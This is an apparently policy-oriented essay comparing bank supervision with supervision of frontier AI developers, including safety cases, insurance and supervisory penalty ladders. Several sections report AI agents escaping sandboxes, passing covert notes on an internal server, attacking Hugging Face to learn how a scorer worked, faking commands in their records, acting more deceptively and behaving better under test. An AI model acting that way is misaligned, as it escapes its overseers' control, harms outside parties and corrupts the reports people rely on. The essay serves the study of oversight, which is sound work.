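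METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covered the same question for Claude Opus 4.6. METR found the evidence generally clear but wanted more analysis in places. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) was more critical. Anthropic had relied partly on staff surveys, and METR replied that its own research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked that AI could greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it, and expected Anthropic to revise the report.

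This is much like a supervisor questioning a bank's correlation figure, except that Anthropic, unlike a bank, can decline to discuss it. Zvi Mowshowitz noted in his blog post *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) that the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee it, could have requested an outside review of the August 2026 report but did not.

### OpenAI's safeguards and the attack on Hugging Face

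OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July while OpenAI was testing them on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model has to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string of text. The agents ran in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that should have kept them off the internet. OpenAI had tested and validated the sandbox beforehand, according to its report *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

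The Future of Life Institute, an outside assessor, also ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment that month, with a C+, based on evidence up to 3 June. By then, agents in training had been leaving each other notes on an internal server since 12 May. One of OpenAI's teams had noticed this in late May, along with forbidden internet access.

On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the server. The security team blocked the route it knew about and rebuilt the server, which erased the notes. The people leading the response did not know that agents had been using the server to communicate, and OpenAI restarted the tests. By 8 July the agents had found a new way to leave messages, and three days later they attacked Hugging Face.

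METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from Redwood Research, reports about 1,200 agents on the message board, about 700 of whom joined the attack. The agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. They had worked out how to produce the hidden text anyway, but believed the automatic scorer would check how they got it. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

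OpenAI already had monitors that might have stopped the attack. They read the reasoning that models write down as they work, and they covered many training runs and most internal coding, but not these tests. When OpenAI later ran the monitors on the records, it found that they would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. The agents also ran without the instructions and filters that OpenAI puts around its public products. In later tests, adding ChatGPT's instructions and filters made attempts to compromise infrastructure rarer, in some cases by a factor of 100 or more.

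A supervisor could have found this gap by asking OpenAI to list every place where its most capable models ran and which monitors covered each one. The supervisor would not have needed to know about any flaw in the software.

METR did not check OpenAI's claim about the monitors, so the finding that matters most to a regulator rests on the company's own test. The two had agreed on seven questions, none of them about how well safeguards work. OpenAI chose the dates to examine, could remove any non-public information except the terms of the work, and gave METR no access to the main model involved. However, METR took no payment, and it praised OpenAI for sharing more data whenever METR asked.

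### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 a Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe (Haddon-Cave, 2017, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*). Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the 2009 official review, found that the aircraft's safety case should have identified the danger.

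The Nimrod safety case took almost four years and cost over £400,000, according to the summary of the Haddon-Cave review in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. Haddon-Cave called it "a lamentable job from start to finish" that missed the key dangers. He blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" after 30 years of flying, which had turned the work into a "tickbox" exercise, as quoted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. Banks' ICAAPs got worse partly for a different reason, because frankness could hurt the bank.

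Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases, but he proposed that they be short, proportionate, easy to understand and written in-house, according to Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’*. He also wanted to rename them "risk cases", so that their writers would look for dangers instead of setting out to prove safety. The government accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations but rejected the new name, according to the UK MAA's *5 years on from Haddon-Cave* (2014).

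Supporters of safety cases for AI can make a similar reply. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* quotes Lord Cullen, who led an inquiry into a British rail disaster, describing safety cases as an aid to thinking about risk and "not an end in themselves". An explicit argument is also easier to criticize. METR could point to the missing step in Anthropic's reasoning about automated research because Anthropic had written the reasoning down.

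Stelling and colleagues list three usual arguments in AI safety cases: the model is unable to do the harm, safeguards would stop it, or it is unlikely to try. OpenAI could hardly have used the first argument for the ExploitGym tests, since their purpose was to find out how well the models could attack software. A case based on safeguards would have rested on the sandbox. An author who trusted the sandbox might have listed only the tests it had passed, much as the Nimrod safety case relied on the aircraft's record. A reader whose job was to doubt the case might have asked what would happen if the sandbox failed, and learned that nobody was monitoring the agents inside it.

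### Loss data

Bank supervisors can challenge a bank's risk assessment effectively because they have loss data, their own estimates, many similar banks to compare, and staff with access to the bank, and because the risks mostly change slowly. AI supervisors would have each of these advantages to a lesser degree.

Banks know how often borrowers default in ordinary years. Developers have only a handful of serious incidents. But they can run their models many times and count how often something goes wrong, which a bank can't do with its borrowers. If a model never tries to break out in n independent runs, the highest rate p consistent with that at 95% confidence comes from

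(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / n

A developer would need about 30,000 clean runs to show that the rate is below one in 10,000.

Such a test could still mislead. If the developer ran it with ChatGPT's safeguards in place and then used the model without them, the true rate might be one in 100 instead of one in 10,000. The runs may also not be independent. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in July. At a rate of one in 10,000, a supervisor would expect about two of 20,000 agents to misbehave. But one agent started the main message board, and hundreds followed it into the attack. The calculation fails here as it did for the borrowers who all relied on one property developer.

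### A supervisor's own estimate

The ECB can compare a bank's figures with an automatic score and a common stress test. METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports started from the company's own argument, so they were more likely to find a weak step in it than a risk Anthropic had not thought of.

For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR also tried to assess for itself the risk that AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could escape their developers' control. The report is the closest thing AI has to a supervisor's view across firms, but the companies took part voluntarily.

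Government institutes can produce figures too. The Next Web reported in September 2026 that the UK's AI Security Institute had tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in a simulation, with OpenAI's filters against cyberattacks switched off. The model carried out an attack that nobody had asked for, on targets outside its task, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. An outsider can use these figures to compare how badly models behave under the same conditions, as a common stress test does for banks. They don't measure the chance of real harm, because OpenAI releases the model with the filters on.

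### Firms to compare

The ECB scored 108 banks in 2026. SaferAI found twelve frameworks to rate, and METR's joint exercise covered four companies. A median of four firms means little, and one company's decision to weaken its framework can lower the standard for all.

Comparing firms also can't reveal what all of them have missed. Almost all twelve companies scored close to zero on looking for unknown risks, so a supervisor who only compared them would have found nothing unusual.

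Close supervision is feasible when there are few firms. In 2014 the US Federal Reserve assigned 15 to 20 staff to each of the eight largest banking groups, according to *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, an essay on the forum LessWrong. The essay counts three to six American companies at the frontier of AI. Teams of that size for each company would total 45 to 120 people, more than the AI Office's 40 safety staff.

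### Staff with access

METR's three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, or about 150 hours in total if each worked eight hours a day. American supervisors spent more than 20,000 hours on Silicon Valley Bank in 2022, according to the Federal Reserve's own review, which PwC's *Our Take* (2025) cites.

The investigators had about 1,300 records of agents' work, many of them millions of words long. They relied on AI agents using GPT-5.6 Sol to read them, and could not rule out that the model, which had taken part in the attack, had misled them. In about 7% of the records, agents had also faked some of the commands they appeared to run, though METR found only small experiments. A bank's loan files may also contain errors or lies, but the AI agents under investigation could falsify their own records.

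After the Hugging Face incident, METR said investigators should be able to run every model involved, see complete records, interview staff, and search the training data (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*). EU law would let the Commission demand much of this.

Embedded evaluators would come closer to a resident team. The news agency ANI reported that in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to having outside evaluators work inside it, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. These evaluators could learn which internal tests run without monitors, which a visitor with six days and seven agreed questions might miss. But a company that invites evaluators can usually also make them leave. METR admits that it depends on good relations with developers, and that not wanting to discourage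 them from inviting outsiders affected some judgement calls in editing its report, though it stands by its conclusions. Bank supervisors also face pressure to be friendly, but the bank doesn't decide whether they return.

### Risks that change slowly

Banks change slowly, so year-old figures are still useful, but AI developers' assessments go out of date much faster. METR's May 2026 review applied only to Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models, when Anthropic already had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's August report covered events only up to mid-July.

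The attack came three days after the first entry on the main message board. An outside supervisor could not have caught that through yearly or even weekly reviews. OpenAI now expects its staff to pause the activity after the most severe alerts, unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A supervisor can't work at that speed, but it can check that someone at the company does, for example by triggering a test alarm at night and timing the response.

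### Proposals for supervising developers like banks

The LessWrong essay draws on a 2025 paper by Peter Wills, who argued that frontier developers should be supervised the way banks are. Each developer would have a permanent team of supervisors with the right to see almost any document and question any employee. The team would start by auditing how the company manages risk and investigate further where something looked wrong, for instance by trying to repeat a safety test that had a surprising result. Wills would also let the supervisor prohibit, delay or undo a model's release. Fees from the companies could fund the supervision.

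The essay argues that the lack of an agreed measure of AI risk strengthens the case for giving supervisors discretion, because nobody could write good detailed rules yet. This is partly right, since supervisors can judge whether a company's monitors cover its riskiest tests without a measure of catastrophic risk. But an AI supervisor would at first lack the automatic scores and comparisons that limit the discretion of the ECB's teams, so two teams could reach very different conclusions about similar companies and nobody would know which was right.

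Critics can also point to the record of bank supervision. Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 even though its supervisors had spent many hours on it. They had seen the growing risks from interest rates and depositor withdrawals but failed to escalate their response. PwC, a consultancy that sells advice to banks, adds that much of the supervisors' effort went into process, and that even the bank's own board papers dealt with compliance instead of risks. Three of the four largest bank failures in American history happened that spring, and in *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?*, Tarullo (2026), a former Federal Reserve governor, asks whether the whole American system of supervision works.

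Other critics think voluntary access is too weak. One commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* objected to OpenAI's terms and wanted access like that of US transport accident investigators, required by law if necessary.

A permanent team could also grow too close to the company. Supervisors may hope for a better-paid job there or come to think like its staff, and confidentiality makes this hard for outsiders to notice. Wills suggests rotating supervisors at least every five years, making them wait before they can join a firm they supervised, and examining one issue at several companies at once. After July, a supervisor could easily start on the last of these by asking every frontier developer which of its internal tests run without monitoring and comparing the answers.

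## What could take the place of a capital add-on for AI developers

Suppose a supervisor asks every developer which of its internal tests run without monitoring, and one developer admits that half of them do. A bank supervisor who found a comparable fault could raise the bank's Pillar 2 Requirement (P2R). That add-on does four things. It absorbs losses before they reach creditors. It costs the owners money, about €2 million a year for the invented bank's extra 0.10%. It comes in small steps, so a supervisor can respond to a moderate fault without closing the bank. And the supervisor can lift it once the bank has fixed the fault. (Whether it makes the bank fix the fault sooner is less clear, since the studies of add-ons measured lending and capital, not repairs.)

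### Why more equity would not work

Bad loans reduce a bank's own capital, but if an AI model helps someone build a biological weapon, the victims bear the loss. The developer's shareholders pay only if a court holds the company liable, and only up to what the company can pay.

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asked which developers could pay a sudden bill of $20 billion, roughly the most he thought insurers could cover. Using figures from mid-2025, he concluded that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could, while many start-ups would probably go bankrupt. OpenAI and Anthropic fell in between, because they might be able to raise the money from investors. Both have grown a lot since then, and Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq in November 2026, so more developers could probably pay now.

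But a catastrophe could cost far more than $20 billion. If an engineered disease killed a million people and a court valued each life at $10 million, the damages would be $10 trillion, more than any company could hold in capital.

A capital requirement would still cost the owners something, though less than one might expect. Banks dislike equity because debt is cheaper for them, but a rule about funding mix would hardly affect a start-up that already gets most of its money from shareholders. The rule would be expensive only if the company had to keep money in low-return assets. If it held $20 billion in government bonds at 4% instead of earning 10% elsewhere, it would lose $1.2 billion a year. A regulator could raise or lower that cost in small steps, but nobody could say how much safer each step made the public.

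Trout doubts that even the cost of holding capital would change developers' behavior much. He asks whether Sam Altman or Elon Musk would act differently if their companies had to carry $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash. He guesses not, because the race for market share matters more to them. This is only an intuition, but it fits an industry whose investors accept large losses for the chance of winning.

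### The candidates

The table compares eight possible substitutes with an add-on. The entries are judgements, and the reasons follow.

| Substitute | Absorbs losses? | Costs the owners? | Small steps? | Can the supervisor lift it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liability insurance or a financial guarantee | Up to its limit | Yes | Yes | Yes, at renewal |
| Wider margin below a capability threshold | No | Yes, through earlier safeguards | Yes, if tests measure the capability well | Yes |
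| Stronger security or monitoring | No | Yes | Yes | Rarely sensible |
| Release to vetted users only | No | Yes, in lost sales | Yes | Yes |
| Caps on internal use or training | No | Yes, in slower research | Yes | Yes |
| More frequent outside testing | No | A little | Yes | Yes |
| Periodic fines | No | Yes | Yes | Stop with the breach |
| Halt | No | Heavily | No | Yes, with clear conditions |

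Capital absorbs a loss whatever its cause. Insurance is the only one of these substitutes that also absorbs losses. Most of the others make harm less likely or limit it, which works only if someone has correctly guessed how the harm could happen. In July, OpenAI's security team blocked the route it knew its agents were using, and the agents found another.

### Insurance and guarantees

The closest precedent for insurance is nuclear power. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposed that frontier developers should face limited, strict and exclusive liability for events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. Victims would not have to prove carelessness (strict liability) and could claim only from the developer (exclusive liability). Developers would also have to buy insurance. Trout presents this as a supplement to regulation.

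His later article explains how such a scheme could fail because of its details. If every company that uses AI had to insure itself for $100 million against all kinds of harm, insurers would compete on price and exclude catastrophes from their coverage. The largest developers would use *captives*, subsidiaries that insure only their parent company. A guarantee from a parent company would have the same weakness as a captive, because no independent party would inspect the risk.

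Trout prefers to require the few developers at the frontier to carry at least $2 billion of cover for named catastrophic risks, without using captives (insurers owned by the companies they insure). Insurers told him they might cover a few hundred million dollars for a yearly premium of 6% to 10% of the limit. He expects nobody to offer cover much above $500 million. Governments could then encourage developers to form a mutual, an insurer that its customers own, and threaten to make the insurance industry provide the cover if the developers refused. At a premium of 10%, cover of $2 billion would cost $200 million a year.

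An insurer with $2 billion at stake has good reason to inspect its customers, and it can raise the premium when it finds a fault and lower it after the repair. In principle, this makes insurance the best match for a capital add-on. But insurers need to price the risk, and they have almost no loss data, just as bank supervisors had little for climate risk. Trout, who works for a company that underwrites AI risks, acknowledges this difficulty. The company did not fund the article.

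The insurer's incentives also depend on the liability rule. If a developer pays only when it falls below industry practice, a single insurer for the whole industry can save money by keeping that practice low. Under strict liability, the insurer saves money only when there is less harm. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also wants companies to remain liable for harm even when they comply with new safety rules.

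### Margins, monitoring and outside tests

If a developer's tests underestimate a model's capabilities, the safeguards in its safety framework start too late. After a poor review, a supervisor could require a wider margin so that they start earlier. Suppose the threshold is success on 50% of a set of cyberattack tasks, and the developer applies its safeguards from 40%. The supervisor could make it start at 30%. This is the closest equivalent to a capital buffer, but it helps only if models improve gradually. A new model that jumps from 25% to 60% passes both the 30% trigger and the 50% threshold at once, so the margin has to be wider than the largest jump the developer expects between tests.

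Developers have begun to propose shared thresholds. On 30 November 2026, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, suggested that companies should have to prove their safeguards are adequate whenever their models are about to cross one, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). They did not say who would enforce this requirement.

Stronger monitoring fixes the fault directly, but it takes a lot of computing power. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) gives OpenAI's estimate that monitoring adds 20% to the computing power the monitored work needs. A supervisor would rarely have reason to lift a monitoring requirement, because the safeguard has to stay after the supervisor is satisfied. Monitoring therefore resembles a qualitative measure more than an add-on.

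Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, tries to connect risk and safeguards by formula, as risk-weighted assets (RWA) do for banks. His main measure is:

effective compute-at-risk = training compute × autonomy × reach

Autonomy and reach are numbers from 0 to 1, relative to the most autonomous and most widely used systems in the industry. A model that took 10²⁶ operations to train, with autonomy of 0.8 and reach of 0.5, scores 4 × 10²⁵. If the developer halves the model's reach, the score halves too. A higher score would bring tighter isolation, fewer tools, slower release and more audits. Mehta would also relax these controls when capabilities advance slowly, partly because he thinks such rules are more likely to survive a change of government.

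The formula makes a model in a sealed test environment look almost harmless, however capable it is, because its reach is close to zero. Mehta recognises this gap and therefore sets a small minimum for reach. But OpenAI's agents were in such an environment when they broke out and attacked Hugging Face, which suggests that the minimum should not be small.

Mehta's second measure counts the hours that experts spend trying to make the model misbehave, weighted by their independence and access. With his provisional weights, 1,000 hours from independent testers who can only send the model questions count as 200, while the same hours with full access to its internals count as 1,000. A developer could therefore reduce its required safeguards by giving outsiders better access. The paper contains no experiments, and Mehta proposes pilots to test whether the measures work.

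More outside testing costs a developer little, so it is a weak penalty. It is mainly useful as evidence for imposing or lifting other measures. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), METR and Redwood Research reported in October that a pilot review had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. Agents could have used one to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed everything that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes. A bank supervisor would not normally lift a measure on the basis of unverified fixes.

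### Limited release and caps on use

OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 is the clearest example of limited access. OpenAI had classed it as its first model at the "Critical" level for cyberattacks, so it gave the model to a limited set of organisations first and planned to widen access over the following days. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities, and the public version refuses advanced cyber requests.

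A supervisor could use the same method in steps, by adding or removing groups of users or switching off one risky function. The owners lose sales while the limit lasts. But limited release does nothing about harm that starts inside the company. The attack on Hugging Face took place during testing, so vetting customers could not have prevented it.

Caps on internal use address that problem. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Amodei proposes five principles for American legislation. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) lists them:

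- risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally;
- independent testing, with government power to block unsafe models;
- outside evaluators with the same access as employees;
- a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model may help build its successor;
- safety thresholds that a company must meet before it advances further.

Gupta reports in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model* that Amodei compares the waiting period to a "control rod" in a nuclear reactor. A supervisor could vary its length. If a developer finishes a new model every 120 days, a 90-day wait takes up three-quarters of that time, while the 14-day wait in Anthropic's own trial would take up about 12%. Critics such as Representative Greg Casar think slowing development is not enough and want a permanent ban on AI that people can't control.

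### Fines that cost more than the repair

A daily fine gives a company a reason to hurry only if the fine is more than the company saves by waiting. Suppose a developer with yearly revenue of €20 billion has unmonitored agents that use €500 million of computing power a year. If monitoring adds 20% to that, it would cost €100 million a year, or about €270,000 a day. The ECB charged Crédit Agricole, which has similar revenue, about €100,700 a day. At that rate, the developer would save money by staying in breach.

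Fines alone also leave the danger in place while the company pays. They work better together with a restriction on the unsafe activity.

### The halts of 2026

OpenAI stopped some of its own work several times in 2026. In July it paused staff access to a model for long tasks after seeing failures that its tests had missed. It restored limited access after building new tests and monitoring, as it explained in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026).

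In August OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for models it planned to release. In this stage of training, a model learns from rewards for good results. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the pause to the Hugging Face attack and early evidence about Astra's cyber capabilities. That pause lasted two weeks. The largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, while other Astra work waited until the company moved it to safer computers. A halt can therefore be partial, with separate conditions for each kind of work.

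After a research model used a configuration error in September to get limited access to the internet, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days and set teams of agents to look for ways out of their sandboxes. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and could escape, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October. The company decided when to stop, what counted as a repair and when to start again, whereas a supervisor makes the equivalent decisions about a bank's add-on.

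During this pause OpenAI also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes the Wall Street Journal's report that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and more often acted without asking the user's permission.

On 28 September OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be full safety cases, though the company calls that an "aspirational north star". According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior executives would review each case and any of them could veto the run. A run would stop automatically if nobody answered an urgent alert in time, and the results would count in the responsible managers' performance reviews. Those reviews would put pressure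 on managers as well as shareholders, which FINMA could not do effectively at Credit Suisse. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines do not cover the use of models after training. In November OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that a model now needs a safety review before each new stage, from research to internal use to release.

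Mehta points out that version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety framework, which took effect in February 2026, replaced earlier commitments to pause with roadmaps and risk reports. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. When several companies are level, this condition gives none of them a reason to stop first.

In November, Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Amodei said that no incident had caused the delay and that he would extend it if progress was too slow by January, according to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026). He called six weeks "very substantial", according to Constantin's *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (2026). Anthropic's shares rose about 9% that day.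 They had fluctuated since the listing, so the rise doesn't show that investors liked the delay, but it gives little sign that a short delay hurts the owners much.

The delay went further than the policy required. But a company can decide against a voluntary pause, and it is least likely to pause when a rival is close behind. A supervisor could partly solve this problem by applying the same conditions to every developer.

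### An illustration: three steps for failed monitoring

In this example of how a supervisor might combine these measures, the developer, the numbers and the supervisor's powers are all invented. The developer has revenue of €20 billion and runs half of its internal tests without monitors. Outside testers secretly plant 200 fake incidents, such as an agent trying to reach the internet. To pass, the developer must detect at least 196 of them and respond to each within 30 minutes, but it does so for only 110.

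| Step | Trigger | What the supervisor does | Condition for lifting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The developer fails the review | Stops work by the most capable models wherever there are no monitors, and repeats the test every month | The developer passes once |
| 2 | It still fails after 60 days, or breaks the limits of step 1 | Also halves its other internal use of those models, bars new customers from their riskiest functions and charges €1 million a day | It passes two monthly tests in a row |
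| 3 | It still fails after another 60 days, or the monitors miss a real attack on outsiders | Halts all training and use of those models inside the company, except for repairs and safety research on isolated computers | Outside testers verify the repair and the supervisor accepts a safety case, after which step 1 applies for three months |

Step 1 restricts only the work with the fault, and the developer can end the restriction within weeks. In step 2 the fine is almost four times what the developer saves by not monitoring its agents. Sixty days of fines total €60 million, 0.3% of yearly revenue, so the limits on use probably hurt the developer more. Step 3 is a halt, which comes only after the developer has had four months and several tests, unless a real attack has shown that the danger is urgent.

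The pass mark has to allow for luck. A developer whose monitors miss 5% of incidents has less than a 3% chance of passing, while one whose monitors miss 1% passes about 95% of the time. A rule that allowed no misses would fail the second developer 87% of the time. These figures assume that each fake incident is an independent trial. If the testers planted the same trick 200 times, they would learn only whether the monitors catch that trick.

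Unlike a capital add-on, the ladder of supervisory measures does not absorb losses. A supervisor could also require insurance to cover moderate harm, but governments and victims would still bear the cost of a catastrophe. An AI supervisor therefore has good reason to act earlier than a bank supervisor would.

### Objections and replies

*There is no common unit.* A bank supervisor can express weak computer systems and risky mortgages as percentages of the same risk-weighted assets. For AI developers, nobody knows how many hours of testing are worth a 90-day wait. OpenAI suggests basing thresholds partly on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text. But its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that the figures are hard to compare between companies and don't capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. InfoCom reports that outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's figures.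 Mehta accepts that AI developers have no equivalent of a bank's accounts to audit, and that ratios and buffers could give false assurance.

The ladder partly avoids this problem because it needs a test for one fault, not a measure of total risk. The ECB's climate deadlines worked similarly. Standards could make such tests comparable. In Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*, OpenAI argues that standards can define what counts as good evidence and how rigorous safeguards must be. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a standards body by early 2027, according to thezvi, though companies that write their own tests have a reason to keep them easy. Even with good standards, the supervisor would not know whether all the safeguards together were enough, whereas capital requirements give at least a rough indication of this.

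*Companies will game the measures.* A developer could move risky work to a subsidiary, train a model to just below a threshold, or buy thousands of cheap testing hours that all probe the same weakness. Banks gamed risk weights in similar ways. Drawing on the Basel rules, Mehta proposes standard tables for scoring autonomy and reach, publication of both the company's score and the standard one, and audits with penalties for false reports. He would also discount repeated tests.

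An AI model may behave better when it recognises a test, a problem that banks don't have. OpenAI's September guidelines recommend measuring how often this happens and blocking a run if it happens too often. The planted incidents in the illustration are less exposed to this problem because they test the monitors and staff rather than the model's behaviour. The developer could still warn its staff, so the testers should choose the timing.

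*Supervisors will not dare to act.* European supervisors gave the riskiest banks requirements at the bottom of their ranges, and ordering an AI company to halt would be a far bigger decision. President Trump argues that strict rules would let China catch up. To address this, Amodei proposes combining domestic rules with tighter export controls on chips, but a supervisor can't control whether governments tighten them.

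Small early steps make it easier for a supervisor to act. Published triggers add pressure to do so, because the supervisor would have to explain why it had ignored one. Approval rules go further, because a model is delayed, not let through, when an official hesitates. *Certified Safe* (2024) examines a system in which a developer needs permission before it develops a frontier model and again before it releases one. It finds that such checks fit well with how companies already build these models but face major practical obstacles.

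That would give the official a lot of power, which brings the opposite danger. Mehta warns that a government could use safety reports to spy on companies' capabilities, or punish a developer that had fallen out of favour. He suggests strict limits on how officials use the data, appeals to a court, and laws that expire unless the legislature renews them. Published triggers would also help, since a developer could show a judge that it had passed the test and the supervisor had kept the restriction anyway.
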